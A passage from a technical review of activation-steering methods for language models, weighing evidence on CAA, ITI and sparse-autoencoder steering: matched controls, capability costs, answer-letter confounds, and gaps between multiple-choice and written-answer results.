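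The count of 9 in 24 is therefore weak evidence of damage, as Raj acknowledges, but it is also weak evidence of safety, since the other 15 settings may have lowered scores by more than a point. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, comes with a similar warning that a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. Raj's paired comparisons are more precise, but not precise enough for a 1-point limit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a formula for planning the size of such a test. By the same reasoning, a harmless setting that changed 5% of verdicts would need about 5,300 questions to have a 90% chance of passing a single test.

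The results at 3 points are more informative. A harmless setting would pass all three tests more than 99% of the time if 5% of verdicts changed, and about 83% of the time if 10% did. In fact, 44 of the 55 settings (80%) passed. Some settings therefore probably did harm, unless steering changed a tenth of the model's answers without making them worse on average.

### Three matched controls

A gain on held-out questions could still come from disturbing the model in a way unrelated to the behaviour. To check this, Raj compared each of the 109 settings with three kinds of control, using 20 directions of each kind:

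- **Equal size.** A random direction with the same length as the steering vector tests whether any push of that size would do.
- **Shuffled labels.** Raj swapped the positive and negative answers in a random half of the pairs, on average, and rebuilt the vector. This tests whether the examples and the procedure produce the effect without the correct labels.
- **Equal disruption.** Raj adjusted the strength of a random direction until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as CAA did, to within 10%. This tests whether general disruption of the output is enough.

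| Direction | Average gain | Settings where CAA beat the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | 0.124 | – |
| Equal size | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Equal disruption | 0.003 | 84% |

These results make it very unlikely that the size of the push or general disruption explains CAA's average gain. But the controls' near-zero averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the settings include attempts both to strengthen and to weaken each behaviour. A disturbance that always favoured the same answer would count as a gain in one case and a loss in the other, so its average could still be near zero. The last column is better evidence because it compares CAA with its controls one setting at a time.

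*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found that random directions can have a sizeable effect. It tested a CAA vector meant to reduce sycophancy at one layer of Qwen3-14B, using 128 questions and 960 control directions, all matched for disruption of unrelated output. CAA raised the logit difference between the two answers by 4.23 on average. Random directions raised it by 1.12, about a quarter as much, but none of the 320 tested raised it as much as CAA did.

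Directions built from shuffled labels came closer, and four of 320 beat CAA. The CAA vector therefore narrowly failed the test that Luo and colleagues had preregistered (p = 0.016, with a threshold of 0.01). They then found that many of the shuffled directions closely resembled the CAA vector. In the extreme case where every pair of answers gives the same activation difference, shuffling can only produce a shorter copy of the vector or of its reverse, and rescaling restores the full length.

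More generally, let dᵢ be the activation difference for pair i and u the direction of the steering vector, with length 1. The cosine similarity between a shuffled direction and the steering vector averages about zero, and its standard deviation is roughly

A = √[average of (dᵢ · u)²] / √[average of |dᵢ|²]

A is large when the individual differences lie mostly along the steering vector. Adding more pairs doesn't reduce it, because shuffling shrinks the part along the vector and the rest in the same proportion. For the Qwen3-14B vector, A was 0.61, and the shuffled directions' cosines with the vector had a measured standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 0.014 for random directions. A quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5, and the four that beat CAA had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

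About 5% of the shuffled directions in *SteerCheck* had a cosine of at least 0.9 with the steering vector. If the same was true of Raj's, a set of 20 would have a 62% chance of containing at least one near-copy of the steering vector. It is therefore only weak evidence against CAA that it failed to beat the shuffled controls in about a quarter of settings. The near-zero average in the table's shuffled-label row is also weak evidence for CAA, because near-copies and near-reversals cancel out.

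Reversing the vector in *SteerCheck* changed the effect from +4.23 to −3.90, so the direction clearly matters. But it isn't the only one that works, since control directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 averaged 73% of CAA's effect. A strong result therefore does not show that the vector is the model's own representation of sycophancy.

### Correcting users or contradicting them

None of these controls can separate a behaviour from other features that always accompany it in the training examples. In the examples for the *SteerCheck* vector, the desired answer always began with "No" and the undesired one with "Yes". Shuffling the labels removes both the tendency to say "No" and any resistance to sycophancy, so a vector that encoded only the tendency to say "No" could still beat its controls.

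Luo and colleagues tested steering on 64 facts, each presented once by a user who was wrong and once by a user who was right. They used two models and two ways of scoring the answers. In all four combinations, steering raised the score of the correct answer when the user was wrong, which is the result a paper on sycophancy would normally report. In three of the four, it lowered that score when the user was right, so the vector apparently made the models contradict users in general. Human ratings of the written answers were more favourable for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose share of correct answers rose by 17 points when the user was wrong and showed no clear loss when the user was right. Qwen3-14B's share rose by only 1.6 points when the user was wrong, well within the margin of error.

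On 1,024 new questions drawn from fact-checking claims, steering did not improve accuracy in any of three models. It still shifted Qwen3-14B towards the correct answers on average, but it shifted Gemma 3 27B away from them. On the original 128 questions, at least seven moved by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction despite the mean rise of 4.23. Tan and colleagues found similar reversals on other behaviours.

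### Costs outside the protected tests

Raj ran two more tests on the settings chosen under the 3-point limit. On Wikipedia text, perplexity rose by 6.6% on average, so the model gave each actual next token roughly 6% less probability. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average, although only 14 of the 56 settings had a statistically significant loss.

The other 42 settings may also have done harm that the GSM8K test, with only 64 questions, was too small to detect. If steering changed the verdict on 16 questions, the 95% interval would be about ±12 points, so a 10-point loss would not count as significant. Chance alone would produce only one or two significant losses among 56 independent settings. The estimate of the average loss is imprecise because all the settings share the same questions, but the loss is probably real. Losses also tended to be larger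 at higher strengths.

A likely reason GSM8K differed from the protected tests is that it requires the model to write out a solution, while MMLU and ARC-Challenge only require it to choose between given answers. Steering acts on every token of the solution, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend choosing the strength that most increases the target concept while limiting how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Adding that limit to Raj's rule would have capped the rise in perplexity directly.

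The original evidence that CAA barely reduces capabilities was also weaker than described. Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to correct MMLU answers, and concluded that CAA had no significant effect. But subtracting the vector lowered this probability for six of the seven behaviours, by 0.02 to 0.06 from a starting value of 0.63. The largest drop came from subtracting the hallucination vector, which is what a developer would do to make the model more truthful.

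In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a second test with the steering strength fixed in advance. When they steered four models towards refusal, CAA stayed within a 2-point limit on lost accuracy on all four. It failed their test of control on every model, partly because the threshold was strict. To pass, a method had to raise the probability of refusing by at least 0.15, to at least 0.70, and CAA raised it by 0.04 to 0.16. The method they call ITI lost more accuracy than the limit allowed on all four models, but their version adds one classifier direction to the residual stream instead of shifting selected attention heads.

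Side effects were larger in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. They generally grew with the strength of the intended effect. On the 2-billion-parameter model, steering with the difference between average activations raised the target concept's score by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2. It also lowered relevance to the instruction by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26, a combined loss larger than the gain. The study fixed the layer for all single-layer methods at about three-quarters of the way through this model, later than any layer Raj selected on other models. A different layer might have given a better trade-off.

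Steering one behaviour can also change another. When Raj applied vectors at equal relative strength, the average change in the other six behaviours was 3.6 points at 42% of the model's depth, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths tested. The selection rule often chose layers near that depth, so the best layers for steering may also have the most spillover. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) found that steering largely preserved general abilities and related behaviours under normal conditions, but consistently failed to preserve the related behaviours when the inputs changed.

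### Layers and strengths across models

The best layer was fairly stable within a model but not between models. Raj's rule gave layers 11–13 on Llama 2, 12–16 on Llama 3.1, 13–15 on Mistral and 17–19 on Qwen2.5. Qwen has 28 layers and the others have 32, so its best layers were at 63–70% of the model's depth, compared with 35–52% for the rest. Ding and colleagues independently chose layer 13 for Llama 2 7B and layer 17 for Qwen2.5 7B, and Panickssery and colleagues had also chosen layer 13 for Llama 2 7B. This agreement suggests that the best layer depends on the model rather than on the particular search. Because it differs between models, copying a layer number from Llama to Qwen would give a misleadingly poor result.

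Strengths are even harder to copy. Ding and colleagues found α = 1 best for CAA on four models, while three other methods needed α = 20 on three of those models and α = 2 on Gemma 7B. α is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the vector and the size of the activations it modifies. Raj therefore also reported relative strength, the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activation at that layer. Relative strength makes interventions easier to compare and correlated strongly with the damage to text prediction (0.82), but each model still needs its own search.

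### TruthfulQA and written answers

Raj applied the hallucination vectors, without further tuning, to 150 two-option TruthfulQA questions. The vectors came from other questions, so the objection that ITI trains on its own benchmark does not apply. Steering against hallucination raised the probability of the true answer by 9.2 points on Llama 2, 5.1 on Mistral and 4.2 on Llama 3.1. On Qwen2.5, the probability fell by 1.8 points, which was not significant. Steering towards hallucination lowered the probability on all four models, by 3.5 to 7.5 points.

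These opposite shifts are good evidence that steering doesn't merely damage the models, since damage should push their answers towards 50% in both cases. The vectors may still encode general scepticism, because many of the training pairs contrast accepting a false premise with rejecting it.

Transfer was weaker for sycophancy. Raj built vectors from questions about either language research or politics and tested them on the other topic. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases and was significant in 9. Vectors that had worked on their original topic typically kept a little under half of their effect on the new one.

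Raj tested written answers with 24 prompts per behaviour on each model. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, without labels showing which answers came from steered models.

| Behaviour | Steered against it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

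Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. Steering down weakened refusal, but steering up did not strengthen it. Steering against hallucination slightly raised the hallucination score, even though the same vectors had made three of the four models more truthful on TruthfulQA's fixed answers.

The averages leave out some of the worst failures. In 12 of the 288 sets of three answers, at least one answer had not finished after 4,096 tokens, and Raj removed the whole set before scoring. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, where 7 of 24 answers did not finish within that limit when steered against refusal and 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. No human checked the judge's scores, so the small differences for refusal and hallucination are uncertain. The drop of almost a full point in sycophancy is much harder to attribute to errors by the judge, but the scores don't show whether the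 models became more accurate or just more likely to disagree.

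## Multiple-choice gains and what the model writes

Much of the evidence for CAA comes from questions with two lettered options, but users mostly ask models to write. In Raj's tests, vectors that reliably changed the choice between two options had less consistent effects on written answers. One possible reason is that a vector changes which letter the model prefers rather than the underlying behaviour. This happens when researchers always put the same meaning under the same letter. But letter preference explains little of the average effect of the published CAA vectors, and the multiple-choice and written results still disagree for two of the three behaviours re-tested.

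### Scoring continuations instead of letters

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, set four requirements for a test of steering:

1. It should resemble open-ended generation.
2. It should take account of the probabilities behind the text, as well as the text itself.
3. It should allow comparisons between behaviours.
4. It should compare the steered model with an informative baseline.

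One of their examples illustrates the second requirement. They told Llama 2 7B Chat to be farsighted, added the vector for preferring immediate rewards, and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. The model wrote that it would prefer the "latter" option, so steering seemed to have failed. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39 at that point, and "shorter" and "short" had a combined probability of 0.16. Another random draw could easily have produced the opposite answer. None of the unsteered model's ten most probable words favoured the short term.

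The main test used open-ended prompts from the CAA paper. GPT-4 wrote two continuations for each prompt, one matching the behaviour and one opposing it. The test measured how steering changed the log-likelihood of each continuation, on a rescaled axis. The table covers the quarter of continuations on which the unsteered model was furthest from the target behaviour, meaning the least likely matching ones and the most likely opposing ones. The last column adds the two changes.

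| Intervention | Rise in matching continuations | Fall in opposing continuations | Wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, towards truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| CAA, against hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| CAA, towards hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| CAA, towards accepting correction | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| CAA, towards immediate rewards | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

ITI made true continuations more likely and false ones less likely. CAA against hallucination worked mainly by making false continuations less likely, and CAA's vector for immediate rewards lowered the likelihood of both kinds of continuation. Pres and colleagues concluded that CAA performs worse than its original paper reported. CAA still widened the gap in likelihood between the two kinds in every row of their table, though for accepting correction the effect disappeared once they included three-quarters of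 the continuations.

These numbers are a rough guide at best. Pres and colleagues gave no confidence intervals, and they rescaled each model's scores using its two most extreme continuations, so a change in either one shifts all the other scores. They also tested each method at a single strength, so the table does not show that ITI is generally better than CAA. They scored the sycophancy vector only on true and false statements, where it had almost no effect, so the result does not show whether it changes sycophancy.

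In their best-known example, which concerns accepting correction, they asked the steered model to authorise a change that would make its tone more formal. The model chose "Yes, I authorize this change" when the question listed two options, but when they removed the options, it wrote that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

This is one randomly sampled answer per format, and as the car example showed, a single answer is weak evidence. A system prompt had also told the model never to let users change it. In an answer that Panickssery and colleagues published to the same question, at the same steering strength but apparently without that system prompt, the model authorised the change. Across 50 open questions, their vector raised the model's willingness to accept correction, as rated by GPT-4, from 2.82 to 4.70 out of 10. So the vector can affect written answers, even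 if it failed in this case.

### Moving the answer letters

A multiple-choice gain is easier to interpret if researchers change the answer letters after building the steering vector. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* with NormBank, a dataset in which the same behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. For example, cooking food on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef.

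The CAA vectors were built from pairs of contexts with different labels. In every prompt used to build them, A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected, so a vector from "taboo" to "expected" was also a vector from A to C.

They then kept the vector, layer and strength fixed and changed what the letters meant in the test questions. For example, A might now mean "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". If the vector encodes the meaning, it should raise A relative to B. If it encodes the old letters, it should still raise C relative to A, which now moves the model from "expected" towards "normal".

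If steering changes the scores of A, B and C by −1, 0 and +1, the two effects in this example are

old-letter effect = change in C − change in A = 1 − (−1) = 2

meaning effect = change in A − change in B = −1 − 0 = −1

With the original letters, both effects would be 2, so the original test cannot distinguish them. The next table gives the measured effects, averaged over four models and the three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

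| Meaning of A, B, C | Old-letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The effects are in natural-log units, so an effect of 4.63 multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by about 100. After reassignment, the old-letter effect stayed between 3.00 and 4.13, while the meaning effect ranged from −0.97 to 2.18.

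The vector did carry some meaning. Averaging over all six assignments separates the two influences, because each meaning then appears equally often under each letter. The averages are 3.6 for the old letter and 1.0 for the meaning, which add up to almost exactly the original effect. About four-fifths of the apparent gain came from the letters and a fifth from the meaning.

The unsteered models classified only 47–51% of the NormBank examples correctly, where guessing would give 33%, so they may have understood little of the meanings. But when Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs that a model had classified correctly under all six assignments, the old letters still had the larger effect.

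They also replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, and shuffled the order of the options. The effect followed a symbol's place in its sequence (C, Z or 3) more than its row on the page. It was much weaker with new symbols. On Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with the original letters to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with numbers. Qwen2.5 was an exception in this larger test, where its meaning effect (2.20) was larger than its old-letter effect (1.55).

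### The part of the vector that moves letters

To locate the letter effect inside the vector, Gao and colleagues calculated which small changes to an activation would most increase the model's preference for one letter over another. Between 4 and 16 directions, depending on the model, captured more than 90% of this sensitivity. They split each vector into a part along those directions and a remainder at right angles to it, so that

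|v|² = |letter part|² + |remainder|²

The letter part made up 15.4% of the squared length but produced 96.3% of the old-letter effect, while the remainder produced 1.0%.

This split is partly expected, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on answer letters. But the rest of the vector did not steer by meaning either. It changed the probability gap between the intended meanings by 0.006, compared with 0.018 for the whole vector. Removing the letter part therefore eliminates the unwanted effect but does not leave a useful vector.

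Gao and colleagues got better results by averaging vectors built under all six letter assignments and rescaling the average to the original length. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 then followed the meaning more than the letter, Qwen did so more strongly than before, and Mistral still slightly favoured the letter. The gain under the original letters fell from 4.62 to 1.26, close to the 1.0 that had followed the meaning before the change.

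Replacing letters with words doesn't fully solve the problem. When the answers were the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected", the ordinary vector raised the target word by 2.85 relative to the other. But a vector built from those words alone, with no social situation in the prompt, raised it by 2.62. Most of the gain could therefore come from a preference for a word rather than a judgement about the situation.

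The effects also depended on the layer. Halfway through the models, the meaning effect was 0.13 on a probability scale and the old-letter effect was 0.07. Three-quarters of the way through, where Gao and colleagues ran their main test, the old-letter effect was 0.22 and the meaning effect was close to zero. Both effects nearly vanished when they built the vector from activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared.

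### Other tasks and methods

A version of ITI showed the same pattern on NormBank in three models. Its effect was 7.54 with the original answer letters. After the letters were reassigned, the effect was 6.26 to 7.34 for the old letters and −3.05 to 1.71 for the meaning of the answers. Gao and colleagues left out Llama 3.1 because their ITI produced no gain on it even with the original letters.

This doesn't undermine the published ITI results on TruthfulQA, because Li and colleagues built their directions from full answers without option letters, and the test also scores full answers.

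The old letters also had the larger average effect on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, although Qwen again followed the meaning. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem on this kind of task. If a model makes most of its mistakes on one label, contrasting its successes with its failures produces a vector that mostly pushes it towards a label and does little to improve the reasoning.

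Social Chemistry 101, in which models judge actions as bad, ok or good, gave the opposite result. Under all five new assignments, the meaning effect (0.07 to 0.20 on a probability scale) was larger than the old-letter effect (−0.02 to 0.10). The layer may explain this. On this task, Gao and colleagues steered three of the four models near the middle, where the meaning effect had also been larger on NormBank. Another possible reason is that the pairs compared different actions instead of one behaviour in two contexts. Repeating the test three-quarters of the way through the models would be an easy way to check whether the layer matters.

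### How far the letter effect reaches CAA's own data

Gao and colleagues' NormBank test is close to a worst case, since each meaning always had the same letter. In ordinary CAA data, the answer that shows the behaviour can be either A or B. If it is A in a share p of the training pairs, the letter's contribution to the steering vector is

letter part = (2p − 1) × (average activation at "A" − average activation at "B")

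The whole difference between the letters enters the steering vector if the answer showing the behaviour has the same letter in every pair, but it cancels out if that answer has each letter in half the pairs. If researchers assign letters at random in 408 pairs, the size of the original refusal dataset, about 5% of the difference typically remains by chance. Tan and colleagues randomised the letters for this reason. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by letter, and checked that they also separate by behaviour.

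A more direct test is to swap A and B in the questions after building the vector. When Gao and colleagues did this with the published CAA vectors for Llama 2 7B and 13B Chat, the swapped questions gave 0.94 to 1.10 times the original effect for hallucination and refusal. Let M be the part of the average effect that follows the meaning and L the part that follows the letter. Swapping reverses L, so

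ratio = (M − L) / (M + L)

A ratio of 0.94 means L is 3% of M, and a ratio of 1.10 means it is −5%. Letters therefore account for almost none of the average gain for these two behaviours. Gao and colleagues did not interpret the ratio for sycophancy, because the vector had not reliably raised the original multiple-choice score.

The choice of layer probably helped too. The published vectors act at layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model, earlier than any layer where the letters dominated on NormBank.

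However, an average can hide the effects of answer letters on individual questions. Tan and colleagues, for example, found biases towards A or B even though they had balanced the letters. Balancing keeps a general preference for either letter out of the vector, but it can't make the model equally easy to steer towards both.

### The published vectors on open questions

If the vectors follow the meaning, one might expect them to change written answers as they do multiple-choice ones. Gao and colleagues tested this by applying the published vectors to the original open-ended prompts at strengths of −2, 0 and 2. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the 918 answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers took the median.

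Adding the vectors raised hallucination by 1.60 points (95% interval 0.84 to 2.44) and sycophancy by 1.11 (0.57 to 1.75), averaged over the two models. Refusal changed by −0.13 (−0.54 to 0.18). On multiple choice, the vectors had strongly raised hallucination and refusal but not sycophancy.

The table shows how written answers changed when researchers added each vector. The first column is from the original CAA paper, the next two are from Gao and colleagues, and the last is from Raj, whose scale ran only from 0 to 4.

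| Behaviour | Original, Llama 2 7B | Re-run, Llama 2 7B | Re-run, Llama 2 13B | Raj's four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +0.68 | +1.74 | +0.49 | +0.48 |
| Refusal | 0.00 | −0.36 | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| Hallucination | +0.56 | +0.29 | +2.72 | +0.22 |

Sycophancy rose in every column, although the 13B result is not statistically significant. The written and multiple-choice results for this behaviour already disagreed in the original paper, where adding the vector made the 7B model slightly less likely to choose the sycophantic option but raised its written score from 0.58 to 1.26. A researcher who looked only at multiple choice would have wrongly concluded that the vector did not work.

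The mismatch for refusal was the opposite, and it also appeared in the original data. The vector made the 7B model more likely to choose the refusal, but the score for its written answers stayed at 4.62. Gao and colleagues therefore confirmed a null result that the original paper had barely discussed.

But the Llama 2 tests may have been unable to show an increase in refusal. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the average change was exactly zero, with a zero-width confidence interval, which suggests that no answer's score changed. The simplest explanation is that both models already refused nearly all the requests, many of which sought help with things like plagiarism. Raj's result is better evidence that the vector doesn't increase refusal, because the unsteered models in that test scored well below the maximum.

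Steering against refusal can also make it hard to judge whether an answer is a refusal. In one example that Raj picked for its contrast, Llama 3.1 answered a question about avoiding taxes by saying it couldn't provide information, then listed several ways to reduce a tax bill.

Personality steering may have a similar gap between formats. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that vectors for the Big Five traits had little visible effect on open-ended answers, in contrast to their effect on questionnaire answers. This is weak evidence because it comes from reading the outputs without scoring them. Many of the prompts, such as one asking for the primary colours, also left little room for personality in the answers.

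### Why the hallucination results differ

Hallucination scores rose in both studies when researchers added the vector, so the two disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gao and colleagues found that steering increased hallucination, while Raj found no consistent direction. Raj's rise of 0.22 on a 4-point scale corresponds to about 0.55 on a 10-point scale, close to the original 0.56 for Llama 2 7B and the 0.29 in the re-run. The conversion is rough because the scoring instructions differed, but the 13B model is clearly the outlier. It accounts for most of the 1.60-point average, and the rise on the 7B model was not statistically significant.

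Steering strength probably matters less than the choice of model. Gao and colleagues used a strength of 2 on both Llama 2 models and got very different results. Raj generally used lower strengths, which could make an effect smaller but wouldn't normally reverse it.

The results conflict on the effect of subtracting the vector, which a developer would do to make a model more truthful. In the original paper, this lowered the 7B model's hallucination score from 3.28 to 2.60. In Raj's test, it raised the score by about 0.22 points, as much as adding the vector did.

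Chance could explain Raj's increase, which is based on 91 comparisons after exclusions. If individual scores typically changed by about a point, the 95% interval would be about ±0.2 for independent comparisons, and wider here because all four models answered the same 24 prompts.

The judge is another possible cause. Hundia and colleagues warn that strong steering often produces garbled text, which a judge can mistake for the target behaviour, such as hallucination. Such mistakes would raise the score whether researchers added or subtracted the vector, as in Raj's results. Raj's judge scored only the target behaviour, not whether the text made sense. Gao and colleagues, unlike Raj, had two people score 180 of their answers without knowing which came from steered models, and the judges' scores correlated strongly with the human ones (0.93). All three judges found similar increases in hallucination,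 of 1.45 to 1.84 points, so a single judge's quirks are unlikely to explain that result.

Picking a true answer may also be a different skill from writing one. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to choose the accurate option on their hallucination questions. The probability of the hallucinated option fell from 0.81 to 0.32, but the hallucination score GPT-4 gave the model's written answers rose from 3.28 to 3.96. That comparison didn't involve a steering vector, so part of the problem may lie in the questions. A model can learn to pick the option that rejects a false premise without getting better at recalling facts when it writes.

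Scoring Raj's answers with Gao and colleagues' three judges, plus a separate coherence rating, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Running Llama 2 13B with Raj's selection rule would test whether its large increase depends on the model or on the higher strength.

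## Sparse autoencoder steering against prompting

CAA takes its direction from paired answers, so any difference between the answers in a pair can end up in the vector, including the answer letter. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide directions without paired answers, and each direction is supposed to represent a single concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested them on a simple task, getting a model to work a given topic into its answers. On a scale from 0 to 2, SAE steering averaged 0.165 and a written instruction 0.894. Later papers raised the SAE score considerably, partly by changing the test, but prompting still scores higher.

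### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection. It has two parts. The encoder turns the activation h into a list z of feature activations, most of which are zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = JumpReLU(hW₁ + b₁)

ĥ = zW₂ + b₂

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises

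|h − ĥ|² + λ × (number of non-zero values in z)

so the SAE must reconstruct the activation accurately while using few features. Each feature has its own direction, which is one row of W₂. The SAEs in one of the studies below had about 131,000 features, of which about 10 were active on a typical token.

To steer with feature f, researchers clamp it, which means replacing its activation z_f with a chosen value α at every token. They leave the other features alone, decode the result, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything else cancels, which leaves

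h′ = h + (α − z_f)d

where d is the feature's direction. If d is (0.6, 0.8) and α is 10, a token on which the feature is inactive moves by (6, 8), and a token on which it already has a value of 2 moves by (4.8, 6.4). Clamping is therefore ordinary vector steering with a strength that allows for how much of the concept is already present, which CAA does not do.

The training data have no labels, so someone has to work out what each feature represents. Researchers usually show a language model the texts on which the feature is most active and ask it for a description. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts these descriptions for Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

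These labels describe what activates a feature, which may differ from what the feature does when amplified. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a Gemma 2 2B feature that was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school school school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Such mismatches seem common. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, among features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, 70.7% had different input and output meanings.

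Researchers expected SAEs to give precise control because many SAE features seemed to respond to a single concept, whereas individual neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated ones. In 2024, Anthropic researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model mentioned the bridge in its answers. With tens of thousands of features, a developer might find one for almost any concept without collecting examples of it.

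### The AxBench test

AxBench covers the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. Each of the four model-layer pairs has 500 concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees". The concepts come from automatically generated labels for SAE features, so every concept has a matching feature if the label is right.

For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary instructions at a range of steering strengths. Wu and colleagues chose the strength on five of the instructions and reported scores on the other five. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it addressed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

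score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and it is zero if any rating is zero. Two later steered answers show the effect. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered towards alcohol replied "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking. Its ratings of 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, slightly below their ordinary average of 1.67. Asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered towards China recommended sights in Beijing. It was rated 2, 0 and 1, which average 1.0, but its harmonic mean is 0.

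A low average can therefore include a few good answers among many failures. If every answer scored either 0 or 1.2, an average of 0.19 would mean that about one answer in six succeeded.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
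| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.127 |

For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction to include the concept, and this instruction went before the user's request. LoReFT resembles LoRA but learns a small edit to the activations instead of the weights. Difference of means applies CAA's method to texts with and without the concept. Linear artificial tomography is the method Zou and colleagues used in *Representation Engineering* to find directions.

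Prompting and LoReFT tied on the smaller model, and prompting was well ahead on the larger one. SAEs scored below the difference-of-means method on all four tasks. The comparison is uneven because most of the other methods learned from 144 example texts per concept and the SAE features did not. But when Wu and colleagues used those examples to find the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the scores on the 9B model were almost the same as before, at 0.186 and 0.143.

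### The 2026 rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench did SAEs an injustice because the automatic labels were poor. They labelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". A feature "predicts" a tag if it is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They compared these predictions with the real tags using

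match = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

where TP counts correct predictions, FP counts false alarms and FN counts misses. With w = 1, this is the standard F1 score. Their version sets w according to how common the tag is. For a tag on 1% of posts, a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss, which favours features that are active only when the topic is prominent.

They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. For each pair, they tried 20 clamping values on 20 instructions. They repeatedly chose the value using three-quarters of the instructions and scored it on the rest.

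On Gemma 2 9B, features from several forums scored about as well as the LoRA reference but below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen had developed the method only on layer 32, but the result also held at layer 17. It did not extend to Llama 3.1 8B, which they could not steer well with the SAEs available for it.

### Better steering or easier concepts?

The rebuttal changes the concepts as well as the method. AxBench starts with a concept and tests how well each method steers towards it. Jørgensen and Hansen start with all the features and tags, and keep the pairs that match best. Concepts for which the SAE has no good feature drop out, but a developer who needs one of them would still have a problem.

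The new concepts are also easier. Prompting scored higher on them than on the AxBench concepts, perhaps because a word such as "dinosaur" is simpler to act on than an automatically written description. LoRA would probably have scored higher too, but Jørgensen and Hansen copied its score from AxBench instead of training it on the new concepts. The claim that SAEs come close to LoRA therefore rests on comparing SAEs on hand-picked, easier concepts with LoRA on the original ones. Training LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags would show whether the claim holds when both methods are tested on the same concepts.

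AxBench also tried choosing features with labelled texts, but it kept the concepts fixed and found no improvement. This is further evidence that the choice of concepts matters. Jørgensen and Hansen used much more text and a better matching score, so their labels may be more accurate, but they could also discard concepts.

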